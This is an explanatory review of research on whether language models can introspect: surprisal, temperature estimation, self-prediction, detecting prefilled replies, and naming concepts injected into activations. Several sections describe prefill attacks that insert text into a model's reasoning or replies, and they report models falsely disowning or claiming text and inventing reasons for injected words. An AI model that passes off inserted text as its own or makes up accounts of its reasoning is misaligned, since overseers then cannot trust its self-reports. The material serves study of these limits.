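For "quince", (S − H) / H is about 2.5, and for "apple" it is about −0.5. Suppose, for illustration, that a is 0.1. With β at zero, entropy would rise by 25 per cent after "quince" and fall by 5 per cent after "apple". With β at −0.5, it would fall by 25 per cent after "quince" and by 55 per cent after "apple". A chat model can therefore become more certain after an unlikely token, though the increase is smaller than after a likely one.

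The appended word also changes the meaning of the text, which could itself affect entropy. A steering test avoids this problem by leaving the text unchanged. The researchers shifted the activations in layers 0 to 39 towards the average vector for each surprisal bin. Shifts towards high surprisal raised the output entropy, and shifts towards low surprisal reduced it. This is good evidence that something in these vectors affects later predictions, though the vectors may also contain other features that surprising tokens share, such as a change of subject.

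A number that researchers can read from the activations doesn't always have such an effect. The same model also had a representation of the entropy of its next prediction. Steering along it, across bins that spanned 0.93 nats, changed the actual entropy by only 0.04 nats in chats and 0.06 on web text. (This test steered fewer layers, so the comparison with surprisal is not exact.)

The surprise signal may help a model respond differently to its own writing. Five assistant models each had lower entropy when processing their own replies than when processing replies by the other four. In a wider comparison, this difference was almost absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats at around 70 billion. However, the signal doesn't seem to determine what a model states, because Asvin G. and Lindsey found that models use another mechanism when they say explicitly whether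 someone prefilled a reply.

### What the text reveals about temperature

At temperature 1, the average surprisal of sampled tokens equals the entropy. At lower temperatures, the sampler picks likely tokens more often, so the average surprisal falls below the entropy. In the fruit example, a temperature of 0.5 would lower the average from 1.01 nats to 0.69. As the base version of Llama generated text, its entropy stayed about level at temperature 1, fell at lower temperatures, and rose at a higher one. The temperature setting is never an input to the network, but it can leave an indirect trace over many tokens.

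A single token is weak evidence. The table shows how strongly each fruit would support one temperature over the other:

| Fruit | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.5 | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 0.60 | 0.82 | 1.4 in favour of 0.5 |
| Mango | 0.25 | 0.14 | 1.8 in favour of 1 |
| Fig | 0.12 | 0.033 | 3.6 in favour of 1 |
| Quince | 0.03 | 0.002 | 15 in favour of 1 |

"Quince" gives the strongest evidence, but it rarely appears at either temperature. If both settings are equally common, someone who knew all these probabilities and saw one fruit would guess the temperature correctly only 61 per cent of the time. Even after "quince", the chance that the run used temperature 1 depends on how often each setting is used. If nine runs in ten use 0.5, that chance is about 62 per cent.

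The evidence adds up over a longer text. If the temperature is 0.5, about 23 choices like this one would typically favour 0.5 by 20 to 1. But to calculate this, a model needs its own probabilities for each token, at least approximately. Without them, it can only judge whether the writing looks random.

Comșa and Shanahan found that, with some help, Gemini Pro 1.0 could judge whether its sampling temperature was high or low. When they asked it to estimate its temperature, it usually denied having one. When they told it that it had this setting, it sometimes gave an estimate. They then asked it to write a sentence about elephants and judge its temperature from that sentence. At a temperature of 0.5, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals and answered "low". At 1.5, it wrote about "relentless hordes" and "quivering scents" and answered "high". These are selected examples, and Comșa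 and Shanahan note that the model's judgement was not always accurate.

Song and colleagues tested this approach more thoroughly, with three sentences for every prompt at each of 21 temperatures. The answers varied with the topic and with whether the prompt asked for a "factual" or a "crazy" sentence. Three of the four models answered "high" more often after sentences about unicorns or murlocs than after sentences about elephants.

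The wording of the prompt would be less likely to mislead an estimate based on surprisal. If a user asks for a crazy sentence, the network assigns odd words a higher probability, so their surprisal is lower than it would be in a factual sentence. The results therefore suggest that the models based their estimates on the sentence's style and made little use of any surprise signal.

The second test, which found no advantage for self-judgement, used only sentences generated at temperatures of at most 0.5 or at least 1.5. The comparison slightly disadvantaged self-judgement, because a model judged its own sentence in the same reply and at the same temperature it had used to write it, while a model judging a sentence from outside ran at temperature zero. Random word choices at high temperatures may have made some self-judgements worse.

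### Which correct reports count as introspection?

Comșa and Shanahan count a model's correct guess of its temperature as minimal introspection because the temperature setting affects the style of the text, which in turn influences the model's report. Their definition fits a philosophical view that people learn about their own minds much as they learn about other people's, by interpreting behaviour. They also point out that a model could do the same reasoning in text hidden from the user.

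Under Song and colleagues' definition, hiding the text makes no difference, because anyone else could ask the model for a test sentence and judge it with no more effort. They require privileged access so that the definition covers only cases where asking the model is more useful than asking an outside evaluator.

The choice of definition matters most when a model infers something about itself from its own text, such as its temperature. Either definition is acceptable to a user who wants to know whether such a report is true, but someone deciding whether to rely on the report needs to know whether the model has an advantage over other readers of the text.

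The statement "quince was an unlikely choice" can be true and still fail both definitions. If the model says this only because quinces are rare in its training text, that rarity caused both the low probability and the statement. Comșa and Shanahan's definition requires a causal chain from the probability to the statement, which is missing here. A report that depended on the surprise signal could meet both definitions if it was more accurate than an outsider's guess.

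Singh and colleagues set a higher standard. They imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. The rule could be reliable and depend directly on the internal state, but they would not call it self-monitoring, because nothing in it represents the state as a state. By the same standard, a circuit that produced "that was unlikely" whenever the surprise signal was high would be grounded but not introspective in their strong sense.

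### Asking models about word probabilities

In *Psychometric Predictive Power of Large Language Models*, Kuribayashi, Oseki and Baldwin (2023) gave six models from the LLaMA-2, Falcon and GPT-3.5 families a sentence and asked them to rank its words by probability in context. The rank correlation between the models' lists and their actual surprisals was around 0.1 to 0.2, where 1 would mean a perfect match. Ranking every word in a sentence is difficult in itself, and these models are old, so the result is weak evidence about whether a current model could judge one word.

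Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, gave models an easier choice between two words. They tested 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters and compared two measures of preference:

direct preference = log P(word 1 | text) − log P(word 2 | text)

prompted preference = log P("1" | question) − log P("2" | question)

The researchers asked the model which of two words, labelled "1" and "2", was the better continuation. They averaged the prompted preference over both orders of the words to cancel any bias towards the first or second option.

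If a model can consult its own probabilities, its prompted preferences should match its own direct preferences better than they match those of other models. But this would also happen because no other model is as similar to it as it is to itself. The researchers therefore measured the similarity between each pair of models and checked whether a model matched itself better than similarity predicted. The pairs included versions of OLMo-2 that differed only in the random numbers used at the start of training.

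They found no such advantage on Wikipedia text, news, grammatical nonsense or random words. With similarity accounted for, models matched themselves slightly worse than they matched some other models. A parallel experiment on grammar with sentence pairs also found none. Its correlations between prompted and direct preferences never exceeded 0.25, even within a single model.

This is strong evidence that answers to such questions aren't read directly from a model's probabilities. It is weaker evidence about self-reports, because the question was about the quality of a word, not the model. A model could have information that "apple" had been more probable and still rate "quince" as the better continuation.

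### Predicting one's own answers

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, found that models had an advantage in predicting their own replies after training. They asked models about properties of hypothetical replies, such as the second character of a reply to a given prompt, and the models had to answer without writing out the reply or any reasoning. Before training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer to that type of question. With 30,000 training examples, GPT-4o's accuracy on new sets of prompts rose from 32.6 to 49.4 per cent.

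The researchers then trained a second model on examples of the first one's behaviour. Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o did, although GPT-4o had the same training examples and is generally more capable. When further training changed a model's behaviour, its predictions about itself changed to match, without new training in self-prediction. The method failed on longer outputs such as stories.

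Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves by computing a likely reply internally and then the requested property of that reply. A model asked about "quince" could similarly repeat the fruit choice and find that "apple" was more likely. It could then correctly report that "quince" had been unlikely, without reading anything stored when it made the original choice.

Song, Hu and Mahowald object that this experiment didn't control for how similar the models were. Two models with different training may differ in which behaviour they can easily predict, even if they learned from the same examples. This could account for some of the 17 points, but it less easily explains why a model's self-predictions followed changes in its own behaviour.

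In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) later tested newer models without special training. They asked each model which word would come first, fifth or at some other place among the first ten words of a reply. Accuracy ranged from 38.2 per cent for Hermes 4 405B to 60.4 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B. The more recent of these models had no clear advantage. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 57.0 per cent and Gemini 3 Flash Preview scored 42.6 per cent.

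Across four tasks, models on average predicted themselves better than other models predicted them. A difference this large would appear by chance about 2 per cent of the time. The comparison did not control for similarity between models, so the objection to *Looking Inward* also applies here.

In another experiment, GPT-5.2 predicted, without reasoning, which side it would take in an ethical dilemma after reasoning about it. Its predictions were closer to its eventual choices than its immediate answers were. This suggests that a model can estimate its own distribution of answers to some extent. However, asking for a prediction might also have made its answers more cautious, which could bring them closer to the eventual choices even if the model had no information about itself.

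Naphade and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B to answer 500 questions with arbitrary words. The model then became better at naming these words when asked what its first word would be, although the training included no questions about the model itself. The program allowed only 50 possible answers, which made the task easier. The result suggests a simple way for a model to predict its own replies correctly, in which the prompt brings up the likely reply and the model gives it as the answer to the question about itself.

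### Training reports to depend on the signal

Training might teach models to use a signal they rarely use by themselves. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained small models to report single internal values, such as the activation of one neuron at one token. After ordinary training on correct values, the models' reports on new text were accurate. But when the researchers replaced the neuron's activation with a different value while the model was running, the reports for most neurons in later layers were almost unrelated to the new value.

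This is called causal bypass. The model had learned to infer the usual value from related information. Its reports did follow the replaced values for some neurons in early layers at tokens close to the question, with a correlation as high as 0.86 in layer 2. This fits the layer rule, since later positions have more layers left to process a signal from an early layer.

The researchers then added replaced values to the training, so that a model could answer correctly only by using the signal itself. This removed most of the bypass and made reports more accurate on unfamiliar text, such as Bengali. The skill transferred to other token positions, but not to neurons or layers left out of the training.

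A model trained on the correct surprisals of its own tokens could take the same shortcut and learn which words are usually rare. It would then report a high surprisal for "quince" even after a request that made the word likely. To check for this, researchers could keep the text the same, shift the surprise signal at "quince" as in the Llama steering test, and see whether the reported surprisal changes.

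## Do models consult their earlier states when asked whether they meant an output?

A user who finds "quince" an odd answer may ask the model whether it meant to say that. To test whether the model consults its earlier states when it replies or only rereads the text, researchers have changed those states without changing the text. In two such experiments the model's reply changed, so stored states do affect it. It is harder to show that these states include a prediction made before the word appeared.

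### Changing the states before the word

Lindsey showed Claude models a sentence, such as "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly", and asked which word they thought of when they read it. He prefilled the model's reply with a random word, for example "bread". He then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" The models typically correctly called the word an accident.

A model can call "bread" an accident without access to its earlier states, since any reader could see that the word has little to do with a clock. Lindsey therefore tested whether changing those states would change the answer. For each of 50 words, he recorded the model's activations as it was about to answer a request such as "Tell me about bread", and subtracted its average activations for 100 other words. He then reran the conversation with the same text, but added the resulting vector to the residual stream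 at the positions of the sentence before "bread", so that the model's activations contained a representation of bread before it reached the word. The model then called the word an accident less often and claimed to have meant it more often.

Lindsey measured this with 50 random pairs of sentence and word, at five injection strengths and at layers spread across the network. Claude Sonnet 4 judged from the first 20 tokens of each answer whether the model accepted or disowned the word. If a model accepted the word and then retracted, the trial still counted as acceptance. The measure therefore captures a model's first reaction more than its final position.

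Several controls narrow down what the injection did:

- Vectors for random other words, injected at the same positions, show how much any disturbance would change the answers. The matching word had a larger effect.
- Injecting the matching vector after the prefill, at the positions of the question about it, did not produce a similar effect. A vector that simply made the model favour anything to do with bread should have worked there too.
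- Lindsey also checked whether the model could still copy out the sentence under injection, in case the vector had overwritten the text.

In Claude Opus 4.1, the injection worked best in a layer slightly past the middle of the network. Injecting about two-thirds of the way up, which worked best when the model had to name an injected concept, had no effect here. Lindsey concludes that models use different mechanisms for different introspective tasks. The attention heads that check the word might sit between these two layers. A head can only read states from below its own layer, so these heads could read a vector added near the middle but not one added higher up.

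Lindsey tested nine Claude models, from Claude 3 Haiku to Opus 4.1. Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest effects, and many of the others showed smaller ones. The small effects are less certain, because he reports each model's largest reduction across all injection strengths and layers. If a model disowned the word in 90 per cent of trials whatever the injection, the lowest rate measured across 50 independent settings of 50 trials each would typically be about 80 per cent by chance, an apparent reduction of ten points.

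All nine models predate Claude Sonnet 4.5 and have been superseded. Later work has mostly followed up Lindsey's other main experiment, in which a model has to notice an injected concept and name it. The replications that Singh and colleagues list are all of this kind. So is *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), which traces detection in open models to a circuit that their base versions lack. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues came closer to the prefill experiment by removing the injection before asking about it, but they asked about the injection, not about a word in the reply. The prefill result therefore appears to rest on Lindsey's own runs, with one wording of the question. Wording may matter a good deal, since *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* reports that naming results depend heavily on the prompt.

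### Replacing what the cache holds about the request

The second experiment, in *From Simulation to Enaction*, used the assistant version of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model. Asvin G. and Lindsey told the model there was a 50 per cent chance that researchers had written the beginning of its response. The model had to answer the user's question, check its answer for signs such as a sudden change of style, and end with a verdict of "prefilled" or "not prefilled".

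They used the eight pairs of prompts from their work on topic commitment. One pair consists of a vague request for a food and a specific one about haggis. The two requests in a pair have the same number of tokens, so the keys and values of one can replace those of the other position by position. KV patching replaced them only at the positions of the user's message and left the visible text and the reply's cached states unchanged.

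Patching in one direction made the model wrongly report that its reply had been prefilled. Without the patch, the model answered the vague request freely, perhaps with an essay about pizza, and correctly reported no prefill. When the researchers replaced the cached request with the one about haggis, the model reported a prefill. This worked in all eight domains for at least one choice of when to begin the patch, but in only five when the patch began at the first generated token. One possible reason is that such an early patch can also change what the model writes, which would remove the mismatch between request and reply.

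The reverse patch hid a real prefill. The researchers began the reply to the vague request with "Haggis is", a prefill the model normally detected. They then replaced the cached request with the specific one about haggis, to match the reply. They tested the five domains where a prefill of 4 to 15 tokens reliably triggered detection: food, sport, chemical elements, art forms and technology. Without the patch, the probability of the verdict "prefilled" ranged from 0.56 to 0.99. With it, the probability was 0.16 for chemical elements and below 0.01 for the other four.

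The same kind of patch can both cause and prevent a verdict of "prefilled", so a general push towards one answer can't explain the results. The verdict depends on whether the reply fits the states stored at the user's message.

The patch still worked when the researchers applied it only after the reply was complete, as the model began its analysis with words such as "Now let me". By then, the cache already held keys and values for the reply that had been computed with the original request in context, but the verdict followed the replacement request anyway. This suggests that the model makes the comparison when it has to give a verdict, rather than making it while writing or reading the reply and looking up the result later.

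### The surprise signal and the verdict

Asvin G. and Lindsey also tested whether the verdict uses the model's surprise signal. They split the effect of the patch into a part inside the space spanned by their average vectors for surprisal and entropy, and a part outside it.

They could not split the cached keys and values directly, because those are not residual stream vectors. Instead, they computed what each layer's attention added to the residual stream with the original cache and with the patched one. Write A(l) for the original output of attention in layer l, A′(l) for the patched output, and P for the operation that keeps only the part inside the surprise and entropy space:

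Δ(l) = A′(l) − A(l)

inside only: A(l) + P · Δ(l)

outside only: A(l) + Δ(l) − P · Δ(l)

Adding only the outside part reproduced the patch's full effect on the verdict, while adding only the inside part had no effect. The information that changes the verdict therefore leaves the user's message in some form other than the surprise signal.

Asvin G. and Lindsey conclude that the comparison does not pass through those representations. That goes slightly further than their test shows, because the test filters only what attention brings directly from the user's message, and a later layer could still use the outside part to compute a new measure of surprise. But the late patch also counts against the simple account in which the model records its surprise at each token of the reply and later consults that record, because the surprise at "Haggis is" was already in the cache and the model still judged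 the reply to be its own.

Neither experiment identifies the attention heads that make the comparison. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) found heads that do something similar in a simpler task. They injected a vector at one of ten marked tokens, or at none, and asked three small open models which token was affected. They read the answer from the first output logits, so the model couldn't use its own written analysis. Average accuracy on injected trials was 44 to 66 per cent, against 10 per cent for guessing among the ten positions.

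One or two heads in a single layer largely determined which position a model named. At the end of the prompt, these heads attended more to the token just after the altered one. When Zou and colleagues redirected this attention to a different candidate, the models most often named that candidate instead, although the effect was weaker in Gemma. A separate group of 32 heads in the middle layers influenced whether the model reported any change. The researchers had chosen the concepts and injection settings that worked best, so these accuracies are not typical. Their results still show that attention heads can retrieve information about an earlier state when a question requires it.

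### Does the model look up a prediction or make a new one?

A sceptic could argue that the model never consults an earlier prediction. On this view, when asked about "bread", it works out what it would have said to the original request and calls the word an accident if the two differ. Lindsey treats this as one end of a range. At the other end, the model reads the prediction it made before the reply. In between, it could start from partly processed states of the request and redo the rest of the computation.

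His injection changed the model's answers while leaving the words and every state below the chosen layer unchanged. The model therefore can't have relied only on a fresh computation from the words, which would still have rated "bread" unlikely and produced the same answers as before.

The middle of the range remains possible, because Lindsey added the vector at the positions of the sentence, and the prediction of the reply forms at a later position. A model that reread the sentence's altered states might find that the sentence was related to bread and conclude that "bread" was a natural response. One of his test sentences was "Fresh bread was baking in the oven", after which readers would accept "bread" as a deliberate answer. The injection may give a sentence about a clock a similar association with bread. The model can still copy the sentence correctly, but that doesn't rule this out, because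 copying can use lower layers than the check does.

KV patching rules out fewer explanations. Later positions can read the user's message only through its keys and values, so replacing all of them is almost the same as replacing the message. After the patch, the context is in effect a request to describe haggis followed by an essay about pizza. The model could detect that mismatch by comparing the reply with the request, without having stored any plan.

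Asvin G. and Lindsey interpret the states at the user's message as the model's stored intention. In the unpatched runs, the model flagged the prefill even though haggis is a good answer to "Think of a food". This gives their interpretation some support, because a model that compared only the topics of the request and reply would have had no reason to flag it. However, "Haggis is" is also an abrupt way to begin an answer, and the model had instructions to look for unnatural openings.

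A sharper test would change the states only where the model predicts the reply, and only in the layers where that prediction forms. In the fruit example, a researcher could alter the ranking at position 10 to put quince first and leave the rest of the request unchanged. If the model then claimed more often to have meant "quince", rereading the other positions could not explain the increase. Until someone runs such a test, the evidence better supports the view that the model checks the output against stored states than the view that it remembers a specific intention.

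The two experiments also differ in how directly the states affect the answer. Claude answered Lindsey's question immediately, but Llama wrote an analysis before its verdict, so the patch may have changed the verdict by changing the analysis. In that case the verdict would fail Lindsey's requirement that the influence be internal.

### What "I meant to say that" leaves open

Whenever Lindsey's injection succeeded, it led the model to falsely claim someone else's word as its own. The patched Llama model made the opposite error and denied writing replies that it had written. The checks depend on how well a word fits the stored states, which is only indirect evidence of where the word came from.

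For a sampled token, this can produce errors without any interference. Suppose a model checks each fruit against its original prediction, in which apple had 60 per cent and quince 3 per cent:

| Word in the reply | How it got there | Fit with the prediction | Likely answer | Is the answer right about who wrote it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | The sampler drew it | Good | "I meant it" | Yes |
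| Apple | Someone typed it | Good | "I meant it" | No |
| Quince | The sampler drew it | Poor | "It was an accident" | No |
| Quince | Someone typed it | Poor | "It was an accident" | Yes |

The two rows for each fruit have the same answer because a word leaves identical states whether it was sampled or inserted, so even a better comparison could not tell the two cases apart.

If the sampler did draw "quince", "I wrote it, though I was more likely to say apple" would be a better answer than either option in Lindsey's question.

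This kind of check also doesn't give the model access to its reasons. How well "bread" fits the earlier states is enough for the model to claim or disown the word, but that fit doesn't explain why the word became likely. Claude sometimes invented a reason for having thought of the injected word. Llama's written analyses have the same weakness. In one published transcript, the model justified a correct verdict of "prefilled" by calling its first sentence "a bit more poetic than my usual tone". The patching experiments show that states at the user's message can determine such a verdict, but the analysis doesn't mention those states.

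### How often do models notice altered replies?

*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, a study by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and the research centre Constellation, measured prefill detection in newer models without changing their activations. The researchers collected 1,527 harmless choices, such as indie or blockbuster games, and kept those for which a model gave the same answer to all seven phrasings of the question. Eight models had enough stable preferences for the main test.

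The researchers then inserted text that argued for or against the model's usual choice. They placed it in the model's reasoning, at the start of its answer or in a complete earlier reply. The model had written this text when instructed to, outside that conversation. Afterwards, they asked the model whether all of its earlier content was its own, and it had to answer "me" or "not me" without reasoning.

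Claude Opus 4.5 flagged between 9 and 35 per cent of the insertions that opposed its preference, depending on their position, and none of its unaltered replies. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on altered and unaltered replies, was therefore 55 to 68 per cent, where 50 is chance. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash also detected some insertions. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3 almost never did. False alarms were rare, though Gemini 3 Flash flagged 7.9 per cent of its unaltered replies in the reasoning condition.

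Accuracy varied widely across four versions of the question. On opposing text in its reasoning, Opus 4.5's balanced accuracy was 72 per cent with the standard question, 86 per cent when the question explained how prefills work and what to look for, and 96 per cent when the model could reason before answering. Leaving out any mention of prefill attacks lowered accuracy in every condition. For insertions in an earlier reply, accuracy was near chance with the standard question and about 70 per cent with either the explanation or the chance to reason first.

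To separate the effects of style and opinion, the researchers had other models rephrase the inserted text without changing the opinion it expressed. Rephrasing multiplied the odds of detection by 4.7 for Opus 4.5, 5.7 for Sonnet 4.5 and 22.7 for Haiku 4.5. Multiplying the odds by 4.7 would raise a detection rate of 10 per cent to about 34 per cent. An opposing opinion multiplied the odds by only about 1.7 for the Claude models, and the effect in Haiku could have been chance. Rephrasing had no measurable effect on Gemini 3 Flash, but an opposing opinion multiplied its odds of detection by 3.7.

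When Opus 4.5 could reason about its answer, it named the cues that had made it suspicious. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sorted these for 2,322 detected insertions, and a single answer could name several:

| Cue that Opus 4.5 named | Text in the reasoning | Start of the answer | Earlier reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual format or structure | 97.0% | 21.4% | 2.8% |
| Unfamiliar voice | 25.3% | 76.6% | 68.5% |
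| Claims to experiences or tastes it doesn't have | 7.7% | 57.2% | 43.5% |
| Contradiction between passages | 15.9% | 11.5% | 50.2% |

The 97 per cent in the reasoning condition comes mostly from an artefact of the test. Researchers can't insert text into the hidden reasoning of closed models such as Opus 4.5, so they put it in the visible reply behind a tag that marks it as thinking. Opus 4.5 rarely writes such a tag when someone asks about games or snacks, so its best detection rates depend heavily on a sign that any reader could see. The cues a model cites may not be the real causes of its verdict, but the rephrasing experiment independently confirms that style affects the Claude models' verdicts.

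All four cues are in the text. A model needs some knowledge of its usual style to use the cues, but it doesn't need to read what it predicted at an earlier position. The study measured only behaviour, so Opus 4.5 may also have made the kind of comparison Lindsey found in Opus 4 and 4.1. Giving the same transcripts to other models that know Opus 4.5's style well would help show how much Opus 4.5's own states add.

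Results from longer transcripts are even harder to interpret. Opus 4.5 answered "not me" for 88 per cent of transcripts in which the earlier assistant turns described seriously harmful actions. The experiment included no comparable transcripts that the model had written, so it could not show how often the model would wrongly deny its own work. On harmless transcripts, Opus 4.5 distinguished its own work from that of other models well in software tasks but hardly at all in ordinary chats, and GPT-5.2 did the opposite. Claude Opus 4.6 denied writing almost everything in the software tasks, including most of its own successful attempts. GPT-5.2 and Gemini were more likely to say an attempt was their own if it had succeeded.

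In one case, the testing software had added hidden tags to GPT-5.2's messages. Opus 4.5 cited these tags as a sign that the messages weren't its own, and its answers changed considerably when the researchers removed the tags.

In a further test with 14 models, the researchers took fixed dialogues from public collections and replaced some assistant turns with text from another source. Opus 4.6 did best, rating a replaced turn as more suspicious than an original one about 80 per cent of the time. But the tested models hadn't written the original turns either, so the test measures how well they notice text that doesn't belong in a conversation, not whether they recognise their own.

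When the researchers asked the models to continue these altered conversations, the models almost never remarked on the replaced turns unprompted, and only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever did. A model may therefore continue from inserted text without comment and still disown it when a user asks about it, much as Llama compared its reply with the request only when it had to give a verdict.

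## How much of an earlier internal state can a model detect and name?

A model can call "quince" an accident without reporting anything else about the earlier states it compared the word with. To explain the word, it would also have to name something in those states, such as a preference for apple. Researchers have tested whether models can do this by injecting a known concept into a model's activations and asking whether it detects anything and, if so, what. Detecting and naming are partly separate abilities, and the evidence for detecting is stronger.

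### The injected-thought task

Lindsey told Claude models that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into their activations and would do so in half the trials. He asked whether they detected an injected thought and what it was about. In one trial he injected a vector representing text in capital letters, and Claude Opus 4.1 reported a thought related to loudness or shouting. At the best layer and injection strength, Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the injection and correctly named the concept about 20 per cent of the time.

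The order of the two answers matters because a model could name its state without first recognising it. If a vector for "love" is active, the model may begin with "I am thinking about", as the question invites, and then write "love" because the vector makes that word likely. A correct "yes" to the first question is harder to explain this way, because a vector for "love" has no obvious connection with the word "yes". Lindsey takes such answers as indirect evidence that the network also represents the fact that it is in that state, which he calls a metacognitive representation, but he did not find the representation itself.

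Researchers can check whether a model detected an internal state and named it correctly, but not the other details it reports. For example, Opus 4.1 described the capital-letters thought as "overly intense", and Lindsey warns that the model may have made up this detail because the prompt suggested it.

In a related test, he injected a concept at the token positions of a sentence. All nine models could report the injected word and still copy out the sentence at rates well above chance. This is closer to what answering "Why quince?" requires, because the model has to distinguish the text at a position from other information stored there.

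### Removing the vector before the question

In Lindsey's main task the vector was still active while the model answered, so the model may have responded to a disturbance in its current computation instead of an earlier state. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues excluded this possibility in their cached design by removing the vector before asking about it. The injection still raised the probability of "yes" from 0.8 to 39.9 per cent when the prompt included the document about introspection, but it made almost no difference without it.

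To test naming, they gave their main Qwen model a shuffled, numbered list of nine concepts, including cats, bread, love, death and programming, and asked for the number of the injected one. They measured the result as mutual information, which is how much the answer Y reveals about the injected concept X:

I(X; Y) = sum over x and y of p(x, y) · log2 [p(x, y) / (p(x) · p(y))]

Identifying one of nine equally likely concepts takes log2 9, or 3.17 bits. When the prompt described the injection correctly but didn't include the document, the answers carried 0.61 bits of information about the concept, which leaves as much uncertainty as a choice among about six equally likely concepts. With the document, the answers carried 1.05 bits, which leaves the equivalent of just over four concepts. The best of 24 combinations of question and document reached 1.66 bits, which leaves just under three.

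With that best prompt, the model identified "programming" in 99.9 per cent of cases, "death" in 89 per cent and "truth" in 86 per cent, but never "cats" or "bread". Mutual information is also high when mistakes are consistent, so a model that always swapped "cats" and "bread" would score as well as one that got both right. The researchers read these answers from late layers with the logit lens. The information peaked at layers 61 and 62 of 64 and then fell, so the model's written answers would contain less of it.

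Mutual information was highest under a prompt where the model's yes-or-no answers were no more accurate than chance. The model's activations can therefore contain information about which concept researchers injected even when its answers don't indicate whether they injected one. Across all 24 prompts, mutual information and yes-or-no accuracy had a correlation of 0.68, but the correlation was not significant in two larger models.

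The wording of the question had a large effect on accuracy. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues asked only whether some concept seemed "particularly salient", accuracy was 68 to 84 per cent, and it was highest when meaningless filler text replaced the document. This question may be easier because a lingering concept can be salient even if the model doesn't recognise that anyone put it there. The model did about as well when the prompt falsely claimed that researchers had retrained its weights, so it apparently couldn't tell how they had altered it.

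This sensitivity can make replications disagree. Singh and colleagues failed to reproduce the effect in Qwen2.5-72B. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues measured only 55 per cent accuracy in that model without a document, but 79 to 94 per cent with each of the documents they tried.

### Noticing without knowing what

Pearson-Vogel et al. and *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* both discuss a replication of Lindsey's task in two larger open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. These models often detected an injection but named the wrong concept, typically something common and concrete. The most frequent wrong guess in both models was "apple", which made up more than 85 per cent of Qwen's wrong guesses at some injection settings.

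Qwen's bias towards "apple" may explain much of this. When the researchers asked it to name a word, with nothing injected, it gave "apple" a probability of 97 per cent. Llama gave "apple" only about 0.01 per cent, yet about a fifth of its wrong guesses under injection were "apple", and it is unclear why.

Detecting an injected concept and naming it also differ in timing. In Qwen, wrong names typically appeared about 12 words into the reply, while correct ones came later, after about 43 words on average in one setting. When the researchers switched off the vector before the reply began, Qwen detected injections about as often as before but named the right concept much less often, especially after injections in later layers. Much of the correct naming therefore seems to depend on the vector continuing to influence the reply, whereas detection does not.

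This result is compatible with the mutual information that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found in the cache. Choosing from nine options is easier than naming a concept unaided, and a remaining trace of "death" could make the model more likely to choose it from the list. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept that their test shows only that the effects of the injection persist, not that the model recognises them as an injection.

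A model might notice an injection by reading its altered state directly, or it might infer that something is wrong. Suppose a vector for "oceans" is injected while the model processes a researcher's plain request. The vector makes the model predict words about the sea, so the actual text is improbable under those predictions, and the model could infer from the mismatch that someone has interfered. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* gives evidence that this kind of inference explains some, but not all, of the detections.

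To separate direct access from inference, the researchers who ran the replication injected a concept vector into a model and asked it whether someone had injected a thought into a different model, shown in a transcript. The first model had no evidence about the other, but for injections at many of the layers it still answered "yes" about as often as it did about itself. For injections at earlier layers, it answered "yes" more often about itself, and an earlier version of the study treated this gap as evidence of direct access.

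The latest version draws a weaker conclusion. The prompt about the other model was longer than the prompt about the model itself, and equally long prompts about the model itself also produced few detections. With a short prompt about another model, the gap in detections shrank but often remained. This gives some support to direct access, but the result depends too much on wording to be conclusive.

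### How a default "no" becomes a "yes"

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* examines the internals of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model with 62 layers. With concepts injected at layer 37, the model reported an injection in about 39 per cent of trials, and it never did so in trials without one. The detection rate depended heavily on the concept and was 97 per cent for "trees" but zero for "monuments".

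The researchers analysed the feedforward blocks with transcoders, which are separate models trained to imitate a block using features that are easier to interpret. They found two groups of features that affect the answer:

- "Gate" features promote the answer "no". They are most active when nothing has been injected, and weaken as the injection gets stronger.
- "Evidence carriers" respond to particular kinds of disturbance and suppress the gates. For example, a feature for geological terms responds to an injection of "granite". There are hundreds of thousands of candidates, and each contributes only a little.

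When the researchers set the leading gates back to their normal values during an injection, the detection rate fell from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent. When they copied the gates' values from injected runs into runs without an injection, the model reported an injection in up to 25.1 per cent of them. So the gates help cause the answer but don't account for all of it.

Naming depends less on the gates. To test naming separately, the researchers prefilled the reply with a statement that the model had detected a thought, then had it complete the name. Restoring the gates only reduced correct naming from 57.7 to 46.2 per cent. The model detected concepts best when they were injected in the middle layers, but named them better when they were injected in later layers. A vector injected late can push the output towards the word for its concept almost directly.

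Much of the ability to detect an injection comes from training after the base model is complete. The base version of Gemma claimed to detect an injection about 40 per cent of the time, whether or not there was one. In the open model OLMo-3.1-32B, for which every stage of training is available, the ability to tell the two cases apart first appeared after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour a preferred reply over a rejected one. Training only on the preferred replies did not produce the ability, and shuffling the labels that marked which reply was preferred almost removed it.

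This training also suppresses some reports of injections. Removing the direction associated with refusing requests raised Gemma's detection rate from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, at a weaker injection strength, and its false-alarm rate from zero to 7.3 per cent. Adding one trained vector raised detection by 75 percentage points on concepts outside its training data, without false alarms. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* also cites work by Rivera and Africa, who trained models to detect injections. Those models detected up to 95.5 per cent and correctly named 71.2 per cent of new concepts, so the architecture allows higher rates than ordinary models achieve.

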